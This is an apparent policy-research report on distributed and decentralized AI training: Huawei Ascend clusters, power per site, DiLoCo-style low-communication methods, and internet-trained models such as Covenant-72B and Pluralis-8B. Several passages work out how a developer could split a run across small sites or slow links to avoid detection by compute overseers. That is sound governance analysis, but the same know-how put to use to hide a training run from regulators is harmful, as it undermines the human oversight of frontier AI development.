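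Huawei responds by connecting far more chips with its fastest links. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks, compared with 72 GPUs in Nvidia's standard rack. The successor, the Atlas 950, can join up to 8,192 chips, and Huawei plans a version with 15,488 for late 2027. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) attributes Huawei's name for this approach, a "group army" architecture, to the company's rotating director, Eric Xu. The Atlas 950 unit that Huawei brought to a conference in October had 1,024 chips in 16 cabinets, an eighth of the full size.

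These systems are hard to classify as either scale-up or scale-out. Engineers call an 8,192-chip pod scale-up because its links are so fast, but at 64 chips per rack it fills 128 racks. On paper, the pod matches about 1,200 B300s, which would fill 17 Nvidia racks. An overseer looking for floor space and electricity use would find Huawei's version more easily.

Epoch AI notes that connecting thousands of chips takes more switches, ports and optical modules, which use power, take up space and break down more often than the parts of a 72-chip rack. The chips are also less efficient. Huawei's Horinger data center, which probably runs on older Ascend chips, has about 2.1 kilowatts of power capacity for each H100-equivalent, based on the figures in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Colossus 2 has about 0.85, so the Huawei site needs roughly two and a half times as much power for the same computing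 capacity.

Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had deployed more than 1,000 pods of the previous generation, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each pod has 384 chips, that is more than 384,000 chips. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reports that Huawei also planned to rent out its new Ascend 950 clusters through its cloud service, starting on September 30 in China and November 30 in other countries.

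It is less clear how much frontier training happens on Chinese-made chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia's after Huawei's engineers couldn't get a run to finish. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia, but only to run its models for users. The delivery company Meituan, however, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese-made chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. If Meituan is right, a developer with enough weaker chips can train a very large model.

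Getting enough chips is the harder part. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are much slower, its output would equal 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. The main bottleneck is the fast memory that sits beside the processor, which Chinese firms are only beginning to produce in quantity. Larger pods help Huawei's customers use the available chips together but don't increase the total supply.

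Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025) describes one of the larger systems Huawei has announced, which would link 64 of the 8,192-chip pods, or about 524,000 chips. Together the chips would equal about 265,000 H100s, less than a fifth of Colossus 2. This one machine would use a third of Huawei's output for 2026.

### One training run on different chips

Suppose a developer wants to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, at 40 percent utilization. An H100 performs about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training. The developer then needs

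10²⁷ ÷ (0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 290,000 H100s

Colossus used about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the servers and network around it. At that rate, the run needs about 410 megawatts. Cooling and other overhead would typically bring the site's total to between 490 and 570 megawatts, based on the overhead factors in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

Now suppose each chip is four times as fast and draws twice as much power. The developer would then need about 73,000 chips and 205 megawatts. The speed assumption is realistic, since the average Nvidia chip made in 2026 is equivalent to 3.9 H100s. The power assumption is a bit optimistic, since the run would draw about 250 megawatts at the efficiency of Colossus 2.

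The table compares these cases with Huawei's hardware. It assumes that utilization is the same everywhere, which probably overstates Huawei's performance because its software is less mature. It also assumes that splitting the run among 40 sites does not reduce efficiency.

| Hardware | Power per H100-equivalent | Whole run | Each of 40 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips four times as fast at twice the power | 0.7 kW | 205 MW | 5 MW |
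| Chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2 | 0.85 kW | 250 MW | 6 MW |
| H100s | 1.4 kW | 410 MW | 10 MW |
| Huawei chips as efficient as those at Horinger | 2.1 kW | 610 MW | 15 MW |

Slower chips increase the total power a training run needs, but splitting the run across sites can reduce the power needed at each site by much more. Going from the best chips in the table to the worst triples the run's power, while dividing the run among 40 sites cuts the power at each one by a factor of 40. Even with Huawei's chips, each of those sites would need only 15 megawatts. Epoch AI generally looks for sites that will reach at least 100 megawatts, and finds smaller ones harder to spot. To keep every site below 100 megawatts, a developer would need three sites with the fast chips, five with H100s and seven with Huawei's.

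For an overseer who tracks chip sales, the chips' manufacturer matters more than the number of sites the run uses. The 290,000 H100-equivalents in this example are about a third of Huawei's output for 2026 but little more than 1 percent of Nvidia's. A secret run would therefore leave a much larger share of the supplier's sales unaccounted for if it used Huawei chips.

A developer can also use fewer chips by training for longer. If the developer in the example takes 200 days, it needs 205 megawatts and half as many H100s, the same saving it would get by switching to the faster chips. A developer trying to stay unnoticed may be more willing to wait than a company racing its competitors, but a longer run gives an overseer more time to find it.

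Nobody would now have to split a run like this for lack of space, since it would take up only a fifth of Colossus 2. A company at the frontier couldn't keep its sites small for long. If the power its runs need grows as fast as the single-site record has, then in about four and a half years each of its 40 sites will draw as much as the whole run does now. But a developer content with 10²⁷ FLOP would see its power needs halve about every two years if chips keep improving at their recent rate, even without better algorithms.

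## How far the links between chips limit a spread-out run

Dividing a training run among 40 sites only works if the chips at each site don't spend most of their time waiting for data from the other 39. Epoch AI shows how bad the waiting can get with the example of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Suppose a developer trained it on machines with home internet connections, which upload about 60 million bits per second (60 Mbit/s), and used ordinary data parallelism. At every training step, each machine would have to send and receive a 32-bit number for every parameter:

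(2 × 671 × 10⁹ × 32 bits) ÷ (60 × 10⁶ bits per second) ≈ 716,000 seconds ≈ 8 days

DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 63 million tokens per step, that is about 235,000 steps, so the machines would spend about 5,000 years exchanging data.

Developers can shrink every factor in this calculation. They can exchange updates less often, use fewer bits for each number, or leave some of the numbers out. The table applies these reductions one after another, using values that researchers have tried on smaller models.

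| What the developer does | Time spent exchanging data |
|---|---|
| Exchanges 32-bit numbers at every step | 5,000 years |
| Exchanges them only every 500 steps | 10 years |
| Also shortens each number to 4 bits | 15 months |
| Also sends only a quarter of the numbers | 4 months |

The last row comes to about 470 exchanges of roughly six hours each, and the machines could keep training during much of that time. But each of these shortcuts can make the model worse, and Epoch AI cautions that developers haven't yet tested many of them at scale or in combination.

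### Training separately, then averaging

The biggest saving in the table comes from a method called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each site gets a full copy of the model and trains it alone for H steps. Then the sites compare how far their copies have moved. If θ stands for all the model's parameters and M for the number of sites, one round works like this:

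Δₘ = θ_old − θₘ (the change at site m)

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M (the average change)

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)

The outer optimizer, OuterOpt, turns the average change, Δ, into a new shared model, θ_new, from which every site starts the next round. The simplest rule subtracts Δ from θ_old, which gives the plain average of the copies. DiLoCo uses Nesterov momentum, which also carries the model some way in the direction it moved in earlier rounds.

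Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, tested training across eight sites that each ran 500 local steps between exchanges. Their main model had 150 million parameters, and the largest had 400 million. DiLoCo reached a perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same data and compute. It also needed 500 times less communication. When they lengthened the interval between exchanges from 50 steps to 1,000, perplexity rose by only 2.9 percent.

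The original method still sends the whole model at each exchange. The links sit idle for most of a round and then carry everything at once while the chips wait. To avoid this, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, divided the model into fragments of a few layers each. The sites exchange one fragment at a time on a staggered schedule and keep training while it travels. They also shorten each number they send to four bits.

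The group trained a model with a billion parameters on 250 billion tokens. Ordinary data parallelism would have exchanged 4,418 terabytes over the run. The streaming version exchanged 11 and reached the same final loss (the prediction error that training tries to reduce). With infinitely fast links, either run would take 6.75 hours. Over a link of one gigabit per second (Gbit/s), the streaming version would take an estimated 8.75 hours and the ordinary one 1,097.

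Larger models don't necessarily need faster links. The data to exchange grows with the number of parameters, but computation grows faster, so each step leaves more time to send it. In the group's simulations, models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters all needed between 1 and 5 Gbit/s to keep the chips busy 95 percent of the time, compared with 100 to 300 Gbit/s for ordinary data parallelism. The largest model the group actually trained had 4 billion parameters.

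### Rounding numbers and leaving them out

The changes that sites send each other can be rounded to far fewer bits, which is called quantization, but only up to a point. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) tested this on a model with 2 billion parameters. Going from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss by 0.09 percent, but with 2 bits the loss rose by 32 percent, and with 1 bit by 83 percent. Simple rounding therefore can't shrink the data much further, although more elaborate schemes may do better.

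The other approach is sparsification, which means sending only some of the numbers, usually the largest. To avoid losing the rest for good, a site can use *error feedback*: it stores whatever it didn't send and adds that to its next update. If e is the stored remainder and C is the rule that selects or rounds the numbers, the site does this:

send C(Δ + e), then store e_new = (Δ + e) − C(Δ + e)

A small change that keeps pointing the same way builds up until it is large enough to send.

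The evidence for sparsification is weaker than for rounding, so the last row of the table above is the least reliable. Douillard and colleagues found that setting some values to zero hurt their streaming method significantly, especially when they chose the values at random, while 4-bit rounding did no visible harm. But a project that trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet used SparseLoCo, which combines sparsification with long local rounds.

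The newsletter Import AI (2025) describes a test of the training method DiLoCoX that came closer to frontier size. Its developers partly trained a 107-billion-parameter model on machines whose connections they had throttled to 1 Gbit/s. They reported that the method ran 357 times faster than ordinary data parallelism with almost no harm to learning. Because they stopped early, the test is better evidence about speed than about how good the finished model would have been.

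### Google's version for sites that fail

In the earlier versions of DiLoCo, every site still has to wait for the slowest one. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes that wait. It divides the chips into groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model. A separate program, the syncer, runs on ordinary processors and holds the shared copy.

The learners never stop to wait for each other. At each step they report their progress, and the syncer collects one of 24 fragments from the learners that have reported. In most of the experiments, the syncer could proceed with a single learner, but it waited briefly for others if there was time. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more data, updates the fragment and sends it back to all learners. If a learner fails, the syncer leaves it out. A learner that returns after a long absence copies the current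 state from a healthy one.

The team simulated how much bandwidth a 5-billion-parameter model would need if each step took one second and the chips had to be computing 90 percent of the time:

| Method | Two data centers | Eight data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 104 Gbit/s | 183 Gbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 1.7 Gbit/s | 3.0 Gbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit numbers | 0.43 Gbit/s | 0.75 Gbit/s |

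The number of data centers has little effect on the bandwidth each one needs. In the simulation, data centers pass updates around a ring, so the bandwidth needed is proportional to 2(n − 1)/n, where n is the number of data centers. That factor is 1 for two data centers and 1.75 for eight, and it never reaches 2. By this formula, a thousand data centers would each need only about 14 percent more bandwidth than eight would.

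The same reasoning gives a rough figure for a much larger model. Suppose eight data centers train a model with 671 billion parameters, each step takes 20 seconds, and each fragment travels once every 24 steps in 4-bit numbers:

(671 × 10⁹ × 4 bits) ÷ (24 × 20 seconds) × 1.75 ≈ 10 Gbit/s

Ordinary data parallelism with 16-bit numbers would need about 940. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google's announcement of the method (Douillard, 2026), describes 2 to 5 Gbit/s as fairly easy to get from data centers' existing internet connections. A frontier run would need somewhat more, but it wouldn't need a new fiber network. This weakens one of Heim and Pilz's arguments, that governments could spot a split run by the huge amounts of fiber its developer would have to lay. Companies may still lay the fiber because it gives them more freedom in how they train, but a developer trying to avoid attention could do without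 it.

The results on hardware failures are also simulated. The team assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so in a system of 1.2 million chips, one fails about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system used 88 percent of its capacity for useful work. Google's announcement compares this with 27 percent for ordinary data parallelism, but that figure is for a system that can't carry on without its failed chips. The fairer comparison is with a system that can, which would reach 58 percent.

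The team did train real models while simulating these failures, on far fewer chips. A 5-billion-parameter model trained with the method on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 69.7 for ordinary training under the same simulated failures. Without failures, the method also roughly matched ordinary training at 9 billion parameters, with slightly better text scores and slightly worse image scores.

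In one experiment, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States. Training ran about as fast as it would have in a single data center, while ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than 20 times slower. The team calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", since anyone planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth in advance.

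Learners on two different types of Google TPU worked together without loss of quality, which answers part of Ball's 2024 question about mixing chips, although both types came from one manufacturer. Learners could also join a run partway through. With up to three times as many extra learners joining at intervals, a run finished in 62 percent of the usual time. Because the number of chips changes during such a run, an overseer can't calculate its compute from a single chip count and the start and end dates. But the syncer logs how much data each learner processed and when each one failed, so the developer would have the necessary records.

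### What each extra site costs

Model quality might limit the number of sites even if bandwidth hardly does. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes with DiLoCo, with sites exchanging updates every 30 steps. They kept the total amount of data the same regardless of the number of sites. The table shows the change in loss compared with ordinary data parallelism, so a positive number means a worse model.

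| Parameters | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

In the original DiLoCo paper, models improved as sites joined, which seemed to show the opposite, but each new site brought its own data and compute. Charles and colleagues tested the situation of a developer who has a fixed stock of chips and must decide how finely to divide it.

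These small percentages matter because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. In this study, loss under ordinary training was roughly proportional to compute to the power −0.048, so a developer would need about 25 percent more compute to make up for a loss 1.1 percent higher. Epoch AI estimates from the same data that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute, and that a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a centralized one.

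A 40-site run falls between these cases. If the penalty keeps growing at the rate Epoch AI assumes, the run needs about twice as much compute as a single-site run. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to model size and number of sites gives a factor of about 2.4. So a developer who split 10²⁷ FLOP among 40 sites of 10 megawatts each would have to make each site about twice as large, or train for about twice as long, to get a model as good as one trained at a single site.

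That may be too pessimistic for a frontier model, since the penalty shrank as models grew, but it is hard to say by how much. With four sites, the penalty rose from 0.18 percent at 4 billion parameters to 0.29 percent at 10 billion, perhaps because the researchers predicted the settings for the two largest models instead of tuning them. The study tested no more than eight sites.

The more recent *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) covers more sites. It tested between 8 and 96 copies and found that a fixed training budget still produces a worse model as the number of copies rises. It traces part of the problem to the inner optimizer, the rule each site uses for its own training steps. Each site processes only a small share of the data at every step, so its updates are noisy. Modern optimizers also rescale each update before the sites average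 them, which gives a different result from averaging first and rescaling afterward. Optimizers that spread the noise more evenly across the parameters reduced the damage, in the best case by 6 percentage points at 96 copies compared with existing methods. How much extra sites worsen the model therefore depends partly on software, which can improve without any change that an overseer could see.

*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that when the copies exchange updates less often, they drift further apart, so their average becomes a poorer guide to how to update the model. Charles and colleagues found that larger models suffer less from this at intervals of up to 300 steps. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) found the reverse at intervals of 1,000 steps, which did little harm to a model with 160 million parameters but noticeable harm to models with 600 million and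 1.5 billion. The smallest model was also trained on a different dataset, which may explain some of the difference. Until someone settles this, it would be unwise to assume that a frontier model could go 500 steps between exchanges just because a model with 150 million parameters could.

These experiments were far smaller than frontier training runs. Google's 5-billion-parameter model took about 3 × 10²² FLOP by the 6ND formula, less than a three-thousandth of 10²⁶. The evidence is good enough to expect only a small penalty for a company with a handful of large campuses, but every estimate for thousands of small sites is an extrapolation from tests with at most 96 copies.

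### Splitting up the model instead of copying it

DiLoCo needs a full copy of the model at every site, which limits how small a site can be. Training with Adam, a standard optimizer, requires storing each parameter and two running averages for it. At four bytes per number, that is 12 bytes per parameter. A 671-billion-parameter model therefore takes up about 8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 100 H100s, and the training computation needs more memory on top of that.

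DiLoCo stores two more numbers per parameter, which increases the total by two-thirds. The streaming version can keep most of these extra numbers in the host computers' ordinary memory, which cuts the added memory load on the chips to about 2 percent for a 100-billion-parameter model.

This rules out home computers for the largest models. It also makes the 60 Mbit/s example somewhat artificial, because anyone who can afford 100 H100s can afford a better connection. It does little to make a site visible, because 100 H100s would draw only about 140 kilowatts at the same power per chip as xAI's Colossus. But it matters for rules about small clusters. The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities could hold a model of about 100 billion parameters by this method, or a larger one if the developer stored the numbers in fewer bits. Barnett's idea of limiting the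 memory of unmonitored clusters targets the same constraint.

Pipeline parallelism avoids the limit because each machine holds only a few layers. A method called SWARM runs pipeline parallelism over ordinary internet connections and reroutes work away from machines that are slow or have dropped out.

Splitting a model across machines can require more data transfer than DiLoCo's occasional exchanges, because the machines must send each other intermediate results for every token. The 10-billion-parameter model that Charles and colleagues trained passes 4,096 numbers per token from one layer to the next. If the model were split between two layers, with 16 bits per number and traffic in both directions, each token would require sending about 131,000 bits. A 60 Mbit/s connection could then handle about 460 tokens per second, and training on the model's 200 billion tokens would take nearly 14 years.

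Pluralis, Long's company, reduces this traffic with a technique called Protocol Models, which restricts the intermediate results to a much smaller set of possible values. Epoch AI reports reductions of up to 100 times, which would shorten the 14 years to about 50 days. Pluralis has used the technique for a model with 8 billion parameters.

Larger models also reduce the share of time that machines spend waiting for data, because doubling the width of the layers doubles the data passing between them but quadruples the computation in each layer. Pipeline methods are therefore more worrying than DiLoCo for anyone who hopes to keep large models off small machines. But they have less evidence behind them, and the calculations above would change considerably if a model can't learn well with such compressed results.

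### Why reinforcement learning needs less communication

In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time writing the attempts it later learns from. Machines that only write attempts don't have to communicate with each other. They need the latest parameters from time to time, and they send back text.

Sending text takes far less data than sending a model. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes, which a 60 Mbit/s connection can send in a few thousandths of a second. Downloading a model with 32 billion parameters at two bytes each would take almost two and a half hours over the same connection.

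*Asynchronous* reinforcement learning hides most of that delay. The machines keep generating text with an older version of the model, often two to five steps behind, while the new one arrives. They also need much less memory than machines that train the model, because they store only the parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model would fit on a single H100.

How much of the work can move to such machines depends on the run. Writing an attempt takes only about half as many operations as calculating the corrections from it, but it takes more chip time because the chips have to read the model from memory again for each token. In INTELLECT-2, a run with contributors over the internet, the machines that wrote attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. The ratio was so high partly because the developer threw out groups of attempts that had all scored the same and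 were therefore no use for training.

At that ratio, four-fifths of the compute could be almost anywhere, and only the remaining fifth would need fast links. The main unknown is how much of their training compute developers spend on reinforcement learning. A site used to generate attempts is also hard to tell from one used to answer customers' questions, because the chips do the same work in both.

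### Large clusters have communication limits too

Very large clusters lose efficiency even when all their chips are at one site, although comparisons with multi-site runs usually assume they don't. To finish a run sooner, a developer divides each training step among more chips. Each chip then has less to compute but nearly as much data to exchange, so at some point the links limit the run's speed. Using more training data per step gives every chip more work, but beyond a certain amount, the model learns less from the extra data.

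Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated in 2024 that data movement would significantly reduce utilization in a three-month run above about 10²⁸ FLOP. At 40 percent utilization, a run of that size would take a little over 3 million H100s, about twice the capacity of Colossus 2. They noted that larger steps or differently shaped models could push the limit much higher.

Nvidia's 72-chip racks have probably raised the limit since then, and training methods have also changed. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo tolerates more data per step than ordinary training, even with a single copy of the model, where the method saves no communication. When they doubled or quadrupled the data per step, the results of ordinary training became much worse, while those of single-copy DiLoCo barely changed.

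Hardware failures are another reason to divide a large cluster into groups. In Google's simulation of 2.4 million chips, the Decoupled DiLoCo Team found that a single group spent only 40 percent of its capacity on useful work, even when it could continue without failed chips. With sixteen groups, the figure rose to 86 percent. In tests on a small model, using sixteen groups slightly reduced quality, but a developer might accept that for twice as much useful work.

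At that scale, a company has good reason to use these methods inside a single campus. Once its software treats the campus as sixteen loosely connected groups, moving some of the groups to another state is a much smaller step, and the decision depends mostly on where the company can get electricity.

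## What has been trained across sites and over the internet

Google had divided a training run among several data centers by the end of 2023, when it released the first Gemini models. Other large companies have since split runs among their own sites. The companies' runs include some of the largest of their time. A few startups have also trained models on machines that independent contributors connected over the internet. The largest documented internet run used a little over half as much compute as the biggest version of Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023.

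### Companies with several data centers

Companies disclose little about how they split their runs. Lockwood's *multicluster training*, a page of notes on supercomputing, collects public statements from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. For the first Gemini, Google grouped its TPUs into superpods of 4,096 chips, and each superpod had a copy of the model. The superpods exchanged updates at every step, within and between data centers. This is ordinary data parallelism, so Google avoided the loss of quality that DiLoCo and similar methods can cause, but it needed very fast links between its sites.

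OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters. Kryś and colleagues say the exact distances between training sites aren't public for either GPT-4.5 or Gemini 1.5. Lockwood quotes an OpenAI paper about power use, which mentions jobs that fill "multiple datacenters in the same grid". That suggests the sites are close together, although an American power grid can cover dozens of states.

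Microsoft has built a network for training over longer distances. Its cloud chief, Scott Guthrie, said in 2025 that the network between its AI data centers could carry up to 400 terabits per second and would let customers train across several regions. Eight sites training a 671-billion-parameter model by ordinary data parallelism would each need less than one terabit per second. The 400 terabits are presumably the capacity of the whole network, not of one link, but a company with close to that much capacity does not have to use low-communication methods.

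*Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that clusters of more than 100,000 chips are outgrowing single data centers, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to link data centers across regions.

The clearest public tests of slower links involve much smaller models. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions and, on that basis, describes Decoupled DiLoCo as practical for "production-level" training. But *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that the team physically used only about a thousand chips in its experiments.

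In November 2026, Core Automation used two clusters about 9,000 miles apart to train a model with roughly 32 billion parameters. The link between them carried 25 Gbit/s. Light needs at least 70 milliseconds to cover that distance in fiber, but the delay matters much less than the amount of data. With ordinary data parallelism and 16-bit numbers, each exchange would take

(32 × 10⁹ × 16 bits) ÷ (25 × 10⁹ bits per second) ≈ 20 seconds

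The transfer would take about a fifth of a second with 4-bit numbers and one of 24 fragments sent per step, as in Google's method. So two sites on opposite sides of the world can work together over a link that is slow by data center standards. The run is better evidence about distance than about the number of sites, because splitting a run reduces quality least when there are only two sites.

### Runs with independent contributors

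Volunteers were training small models together by 2021. According to *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), one group with consumer hardware took 22 days to finish an early run that would have taken a standard machine with eight data-center GPUs more than three months.

INTELLECT-1, which the startup Prime Intellect completed in late 2024, was far larger. It has 10 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, which comes to 6 × 10²² FLOP. Up to 14 groups of eight H100s took part at once, and Prime Intellect approved the contributors in advance. Each group trained alone for about 38 minutes and then spent about 8 minutes exchanging updates. The startup Nous Research followed with Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that had used about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP after 1.2 trillion tokens.

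The largest of these models is Covenant-72B, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, introduced in March 2026. Its compute was

6 × (72 × 10⁹ parameters) × (1.1 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

Anyone could join the training run without approval, and a cryptocurrency network called Bittensor rewarded contributors for useful work. A validator program tested whether each contributor's update improved the model on small samples of text. It also penalized updates that helped more on random data than on the contributor's assigned data, a sign of copying. At least 70 contributors took part in total, but the system used no more than 20 in each round and about 17 on average.

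Each contributor had to supply at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, far more computing power than a gaming computer has. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so eight are equivalent to about 18 H100s, slightly more than the 16 that Scher and colleagues would allow outside a monitored facility.

Lidin and colleagues report that contributors trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, which kept the chips busy 94.5 percent of the time. They report link speeds of 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads, which are hard to reconcile with a 70-second exchange. The method sends one in every 64 numbers, using 14 bits for each number and its position, so an update is about 2 gigabytes. Uploading it at 110 Mbit/s would take more than two minutes, and downloading 19 other updates at 500 Mbit/s would take about ten. The reported time would make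 sense if the speeds apply to each of a contributor's eight GPUs, for a total download speed of 4 Gbit/s. A small data center could get a connection that fast, but it is much faster than most homes have.

Lidin and colleagues also compared the model with others on the same tests. MMLU has exam questions with four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25 percent. In HellaSwag, the model must choose the most sensible continuation of a short text. The compute figures in the table come from the 6ND formula.

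| Model | Trained | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (10B) | Over the internet | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% | 70.3% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | Centrally | 8.4 × 10²² | 41.7% | 76.2% |
| Consilience (40B) | Over the internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| K2 (65B) | Centrally | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Centrally | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% | 84.3% |

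The two earlier internet models did badly. Consilience scored no better than guessing on MMLU and did worse than a Llama 2 model trained with less than a third of the compute. Covenant-72B roughly matches centrally trained models of its size, but its developers compare it only with old ones. They also had newer datasets than Meta had in 2023 and finished training on higher-quality text, and they acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled. Clark (2026) judged in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

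Pluralis trained a smaller model but made a better-controlled comparison. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens and compared it with a centralized reference run. Its prediction error stayed close to that of the reference run throughout. This is the strongest evidence so far that training over the internet need not produce a worse model, at least at about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP.

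Pluralis-8B also came closer to the popular idea of decentralized training. Over 40 days, 330 machines contributed, mostly with consumer GPUs, and none needed to hold more than one of the model's seven blocks of layers. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The network got 63 percent as much training from its computing power as a centralized H100 system would have.

Those 330 machines together did only as much work as 22 H100s could do at 40 percent utilization, though. The network processed about 170,000 tokens per second, which comes to 8.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Judging by the amount of text in each round and the length of the rounds, Covenant-72B's contributors together did the work of about 170 H100s, while Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1.

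Reinforcement learning should suit such networks better, but the evidence is still thin. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to try to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model, QwQ-32B. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which the resulting model seemed to do worse than the original, but they add that the cause could be a general weakness in reinforcement learning research rather than the decentralized setup. Prime Intellect then trained INTELLECT-3, a larger project, in a centralized cluster, though the software may still be useful for a bigger decentralized run.

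All of these projects relied on a central service. Covenant-72B's contributors exchanged their updates through storage accounts at one cloud company, Cloudflare, and the validator determined whose work counted. At Pluralis, a program called the Authorizer admitted every machine, and the company's own servers saved copies of the run's state. A government could have tried to interrupt either run through those companies, without looking for the contributors. Developers could replace these services in later systems, but so far runs with open participation have still had someone in charge.

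Covenant AI's departure from Bittensor soon after the run is a first test of whether such a network can outlast its developers. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that the part of the network behind Covenant-72B had been renamed Teutonic and planned to train a trillion-parameter model. That would take much more hardware. At the computing speed of the Covenant-72B run, a trillion-parameter model that used all its parameters for every token would need about three years to train on the same 1.1 trillion tokens. A mixture-of-experts model would need less time.

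### Whether networks can catch up with the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the compute of decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year. Frontier training had recently grown about 5 times a year. The largest decentralized runs still used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. If both trends continue, the time needed to close a gap of size G is

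t = ln G ÷ ln(20 ÷ 5)

A gap of exactly 1,000 would take five years to close. Epoch AI gives five and a half years, which would put the crossing in mid-2031.

Epoch AI thinks slow connections probably won't prevent this. INTELLECT-1 saved bandwidth in only two ways. Its sites exchanged updates once every 100 steps, and they sent each number in 8 bits. Using 4 bits and sending only a quarter of the numbers would allow a model eight times as large over the same connections. Developers usually increase training data in proportion to model size, so compute grows with the square of model size, in this case 64-fold. Sending updates while training continues could allow the model to double in size again, which would quadruple the compute. Together, these steps would take INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10²² FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²⁵.

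That is still about 40 times below the 2025 frontier, so the claim that frontier-scale training is feasible depends on further savings or faster connections. Covenant-72B supports the first part of the estimate. It was about seven times as large as INTELLECT-1 and used much heavier compression. But it used only eight times as much compute, because its developers trained it on about the same amount of text.

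Epoch AI is more doubtful that networks can gather enough chips. The largest data center it knew of at the time held less than 2 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and some of the rest must sit idle for long periods. But a network can attract only a fraction of this idle capacity, and Epoch AI looked at two earlier projects to estimate how much.

The first is Folding@home, the volunteer project that Long also discusses. Epoch AI uses a peak speed of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for it, about twice Long's figure. A network that fast could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. Kryś and colleagues warn against this kind of conversion because protein simulation and AI training are very different workloads. Simulating proteins doesn't require Folding@home's GPUs, which numbered about 280,000 at its peak, to exchange a model's parameters.

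The second is Bitcoin, whose network equipment Epoch AI values at about $30 billion. That much money would buy an AI site of about a gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Cost is a better measure here than power use, which Long cites, because a training network would depend on people buying AI chips, which cost far more per watt than mining machines.

From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that decentralized networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 and, with longer runs, train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much compute as in 2025. It says the current growth could last three to six years, but that looks too long. At a growth rate of 20 times a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. If growth stops at the upper limit, networks will still be about 20 times behind the frontier, which will also have advanced by then.

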